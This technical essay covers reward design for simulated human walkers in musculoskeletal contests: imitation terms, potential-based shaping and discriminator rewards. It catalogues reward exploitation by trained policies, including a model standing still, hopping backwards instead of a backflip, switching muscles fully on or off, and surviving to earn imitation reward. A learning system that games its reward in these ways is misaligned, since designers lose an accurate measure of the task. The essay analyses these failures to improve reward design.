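Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) provide a little direct evidence for this in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*. They used the 2017 contest's simulator and tried to speed up learning with three videos of running, one each of a cartoon character, a computer-game character and a person. The video of the person helped most, but with only one video of each kind, something other than the type of runner may explain the difference.

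The assumption is weakest where the model's body differs from the human's, as with a prosthetic leg or tendons that can't stretch. People also care about things the model leaves out, such as comfort and a steady view of the ground ahead.

If the assumption holds well enough, human motion is a sensible tie-breaker and needs very little weight. Suppose a hypothetical forward walk scores 9940, compared with the Dancer's 9954.5, but earns 0.8 per step for closeness to a recording while the Dancer earns 0.2. Over 1,000 steps the difference in closeness adds up to 600, so a weight of 0.025 is enough to put the walk ahead. That weight is tiny beside the 10 points per step for staying upright, and it would hardly affect how well the policy follows a requested speed.

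However, such a small weight wouldn't help an untrained policy find a walk. Rane gave imitation 70 per cent of the reward to guide the search, and the argument from near ties doesn't justify such a large weight in the final objective. A designer could start with a heavy weight and reduce it to a light one, though Rane went from 0.7 to zero.

### The case that closeness is another proxy

*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025), a survey of imitation in robotics and animation, recommends using recorded motion partly because hand-written rewards become unmanageable for complex bodies. But the designer still has to define or learn a measure of similarity to the recordings, and a policy will optimise that measure even where it is wrong.

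An imitation reward covers only what someone recorded and chose to compare. A policy that matches every joint angle can still brace a knee with opposing muscles, using many times the necessary effort. The recordings also come from particular people, often healthy ones walking in a laboratory. Someone also has to choose the weights on the imitation terms. If they are too low, the odd gait remains, and if they are too high, the model copies a movement that doesn't suit its body or its task.

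The best reply is that closeness to recorded motion is a much tighter proxy than the task reward it supplements. The 2018 formula compared two velocities at each step and added a negligible penalty for effort. A typical imitation reward compares every major joint, so it rules out walking sideways, dragging a leg and hopping without designers having to anticipate these faults. The remaining errors are smaller, and designers can measure them and add a term to the reward, as Wei and colleagues did when they rewarded agreement with recorded muscle activity.

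The sceptic can answer that the remaining errors are the ones that matter for the organisers' purpose. A model that walks convincingly while loading its knee with several times the normal force is more dangerous for planning an operation than one that hops, because people are more likely to trust it. Adding a measured quantity to the reward also means it can no longer serve as an independent check on the model.

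Both replies seem right, but for different uses. Imitation supplies most of what the 2018 score left out if the goal is to make a simulated person walk forwards on two legs. But an able-bodied recording could be the wrong target for predicting how a new prosthesis will change a patient's walk, even if the policy matches it perfectly.

### Why an added reward can change which policy is best

Reinforcement learning researchers call an extra reward that guides training a shaping reward. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use an example to show how one can go wrong. A simulated bicycle loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forwards now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forwards and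 back, and it scores highest by never reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle rewarded for heading towards its goal drove in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

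$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the amount by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. In the bicycle example, a move forwards still gains 3 extra points, but a move back now loses 3, so going back and forth gains nothing. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

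If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That depends on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best one stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. (Rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor is harmless.)

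An ordinary imitation term is another kind of added reward, because a policy collects it again at every step for as long as it stays close to the recording. But any reward that depends only on the state can serve as a potential, as *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) points out, so a designer could use closeness to a recording in either form. Here are both for the Dancer and the imaginary forward walk, with a weight of 0.1, no discounting and a starting pose that matches the recording by 0.5:

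| | Forward walk | Dancer |
|---|---|---|
| Contest score | 9940.00 | 9954.50 |
| With an ordinary imitation term | 10,020.00 | 9974.50 |
| With the same term as a potential | 9939.95 | 9954.45 |

The ordinary term puts the forward walk ahead, whereas the potential leaves the Dancer 14.5 points ahead, as before. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state that, in general, potential-based shaping preserves the whole ordering of policies by their returns, so it also preserves near ties.

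An imitation reward therefore can't both provably preserve the task objective and repair its gaps. Closing the gaps requires changing the objective, which also adds the imitation reward's own errors to it. Removing an ordinary imitation term before training ends, as Rane did, leaves the final objective the same as if the term had never been added.

The temporary help can still be very useful. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as using that potential as the initial estimate of each state's value. The potential acts like a well-informed first guess, which experience then corrects.

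Malysheva and colleagues used potential-based reward shaping to train a model to run. They marked the knees and feet by hand in a video of a person, at four moments per half step. The potential increased as the model's knees and feet got closer to those positions. After 12 hours of training, the model ran twice as fast as one trained without the video, and it was still faster after 24. They then replaced the person with a poor demonstrator, their own unshaped model after 12 hours of training. The new policy eventually ran more than twice as fast as this demonstrator. They didn't compare the potential with an ordinary imitation term, which might also have let the policy outrun its demonstrator, and they measured performance rather than whether the gait looked human.

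Servette's reward for approaching the ball was also close to a potential, since walking away subtracted as much reward as walking back added. The two do not quite cancel because training discounted later rewards.

The theorem compares policies by their total reward but doesn't determine which one a training run will find, so a temporary aid can still leave the model with a human-like walk that the final reward doesn't favour. How long the model keeps that walk depends on how much longer it trains and whether the task reward favours a different one.

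### When the score penalises a human walk

The imitation term in Rane's entry probably conflicted with the task reward, because the 2018 score penalised the way a walker's pelvis speeds up and slows down within each step. In the paper by Kidziński and colleagues, Rane suggests that this conflict may explain why his score rose slightly after he removed the imitation term.

He gives no figure for the fluctuation. Suppose that the pelvis follows a smooth wave, 0.2 metres per second either side of the requested speed:

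$$v(t)=w+0.2\sin(\omega t)$$

The squared error averages half of $0.2^2$, or 0.02 per step, which is 20 points over 1,000 steps. The score also penalises sideways speed. If the pelvis sways 2 centimetres to each side during a 1.1-second stride, its sideways speed peaks at 0.11 metres per second, which lowers the score by another 6 or 7 points.

A loss of twenty points is much smaller than Rane's 147, but it is large compared with the differences between the leading entries. The winner lost only 19 points in total, including whatever it lost while starting from rest. A model whose pelvis velocity fluctuated by 0.2 metres per second could not have matched that score, even if it had done everything else perfectly.

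During the first phase of training, the imitation term would have outweighed this penalty. If Rane's goal term was the contest reward divided by ten, the fluctuation reduced his combined reward by only 0.0006 per step. Under the pose term from *DeepMimic*, moving the six main leg joints half a degree away from a perfect match reduces the reward by about as much. The combined reward therefore gave a policy almost no incentive to reduce the fluctuation if doing so meant changing its stride. Once the imitation term was gone, the model could gain the 20 points by, for example, taking shorter steps, without losing any imitation reward.

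This doesn't show that Rane's model lost its human rhythm. His three clips had fixed speeds, so the imitation term could also have held the model slightly off the requested speed. A steady error of 0.12 metres per second lowers the score by about 14 points, and correcting it would raise the score without making the gait less human. Recordings of the pelvis before and after the second phase would show which change occurred.

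The organisers removed this conflict in 2019 by averaging speeds over each footstep. They needed to know how people walk to see the problem, but they solved it by improving the task reward. When an error in the score is this easy to describe, correcting it is safer than using an imitation term to outweigh it.

### Learning the measure of closeness

Some imitation methods learn the measure of closeness by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell recorded movement from the policy's. Its output $D(s)$ is near 1 for states that look like the recordings and near 0 for states that look like the policy's. A common reward for the policy is

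$$r=-\log\big(1-D(s)\big)$$

which is 0.11 when $D$ is 0.1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.9. The two networks train in alternation. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

Geiß, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2024) describe *Exciting Action* as the first study of this method for muscle-driven humanoid locomotion. Their model had 92 muscles, and the data came from one healthy man walking at 1.25 metres per second and running at 2.5 on a treadmill. The discriminator received 36 numbers describing joint angles and speeds and the height and velocity of the centre of mass, but no information about the muscles.

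They tracked progress with a measure of forward speed that wasn't part of the training reward. The best walking policy scored 970 out of 1,000, compared with about 210 for standing still, and its joint angles followed the man's closely. The running policy matched him less closely. It had the right general pattern but ran faster than he did, completing more than one stride for each of his.

In early tests with a standard setting, the policy drove its muscles almost entirely on or off. The walk was stable and imitated the data reasonably well, so the reward did little to discourage this. The cause was a bonus for varied commands, which the algorithm uses to encourage exploration. Because the simulator clips commands to the permitted range, the policy could collect the bonus by sending commands far outside it. Penalizing such commands improved the results for both walking and running. The learned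 measure of closeness to the data left the fault uncorrected because its inputs didn't include the muscles.

Wei and colleagues use a discriminator differently in their 700-muscle model. They calculate the errors between the model and the recording, and train the discriminator to distinguish those errors from zero. This training determines how much each error counts, but the designer still chooses which errors to calculate.

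The formula above is never negative, so the policy earns reward for each extra step it survives, however poor its imitation. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 so that it contained no information about the expert. The policy still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it earned 0.69 points for every step it stayed up.

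For tasks with a finish, the same property can reward delay. In another of their examples, an expert goes from one state to a second and then to the goal. A policy that returns to the first state once before finishing scores 2.44 points, compared with 1.78 for copying the expert exactly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias. The alternative reward $\log D$ is never positive and has the opposite fault, since a policy can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that ending it isn't automatically worth zero.

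A muscle model that has to walk continuously has less opportunity to earn imitation reward without doing its task than one that has to walk to a ball and kick it. Staying upright is part of the walking task, and a discriminator trained only on walking should soon detect a model that stands still. A kicking model could, in principle, earn imitation reward by taking human-like steps near the ball until time ran out.

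Early in training, the policy moves so badly that the discriminator identifies it with near certainty. If the discriminator's output $D$ rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the movement has become twice as convincing, but the reward has grown by only 0.001, so the policy learns little. Li, Hutter and Krause describe this in their survey as a central difficulty of the method.

Faults in the reference motion can leave a permanent gap between the policy and the recordings. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *PDM*, a study of legged robots, that a discriminator can recognise the recordings by their sliding feet or ground penetration. The policy can't reproduce these faults in a physics simulator, so it can't close the gap however well it moves. They therefore train a second policy to track the recordings in simulation, and compare the main policy's motion with the second's. They warn that if matching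 is weighted too heavily, the two policies may come to resemble each other while neither does its task.

Muscle models probably face the same problem, since clips retargeted to them also show bodies floating above the ground and making impossible jumps. Giving the discriminator muscle activity as well would expose on-off commands, but could make the problem worse, because recorded muscle signals contain electrical noise and have an arbitrary scale, and the discriminator might learn to detect those.

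**Collapse onto a few motions.** A policy may settle on a few movements that "reliably fool the discriminator", as Li, Hutter and Krause put it, and ignore the rest of the data. *T-GMP* (2026), on humanoid robots, reports that a standard discriminator may merge distinct styles when several of them suit the same task, and gives its discriminator information about the terrain to keep them separate. A model trained on 120 walkers could walk like one of them everywhere and still look entirely human. That would be harmless in a contest over distance, but it would be a problem in a study of how people differ.

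Newer methods train a generative model of human motion beforehand and derive the reward from it. *FMP* (2026), again on humanoid robots, projects the policy's recent movement onto a plausible human one and rewards closeness to the result. Designers can inspect this target and restrict it to parts of the body, which would be useful for leaving out a prosthetic leg. But unlike a discriminator that is still training, a frozen model can't adapt to a policy that exploits one of its errors.

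### Documented exploitation and possible exploitation

The documented cases in which a policy earned reward without the intended movement, or matched the movement with unrealistic muscle use, are fairly few:

| What the policy did | Reward | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated the movement lying down | Closeness to a recording | Animated characters with motors |
| Hopped backwards instead of doing a backflip | Closeness to a recording | Animated character with motors |
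| Stayed up without any information about the expert | Untrained discriminator | One-legged robot with motors |
| Switched muscles almost fully on or off | Discriminator on movement only, plus an exploration bonus | 92 muscles |
| Used over three times the effort its joint torques required | Closeness to recordings, with a small effort penalty | 354 muscles |
| Stood still | 70% closeness to a recording, 30% requested velocity | Rane's 2018 model, 19 muscles |

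Only the last case comes from a competition entry, in Rane's tests without sampled starting states. It is hard to classify because standing still was already a well-known way to collect the contest's own points. Imitating the recording may not have created a new loophole, but it failed to close the old one, even though the imitation term had more than twice the weight of the velocity term. The two muscle cases arose because the rewards constrained the muscles too little, not because of deliberate cheating.

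By comparison, competition teams reported many ways of exploiting the task score or their own additions to it, including crab-like walking and the "fake rewards" that made Ljungström give up bonuses. This doesn't show that imitation rewards are safer, because hundreds of teams trained on the task scores, while only a handful are known to have used human motion for walking. Those teams also published few measurements that would reveal a fault in the muscles.

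No competition entry is known to have used a discriminator. Rane and Servette both compared the model with recordings directly, and MSKBioDyn's reward is unpublished. A muscle model trained with a discriminator could linger near a ball or copy one walker out of 120, and the discriminator could identify recordings by their electrical noise, but nobody has reported any of these problems in a muscle model.
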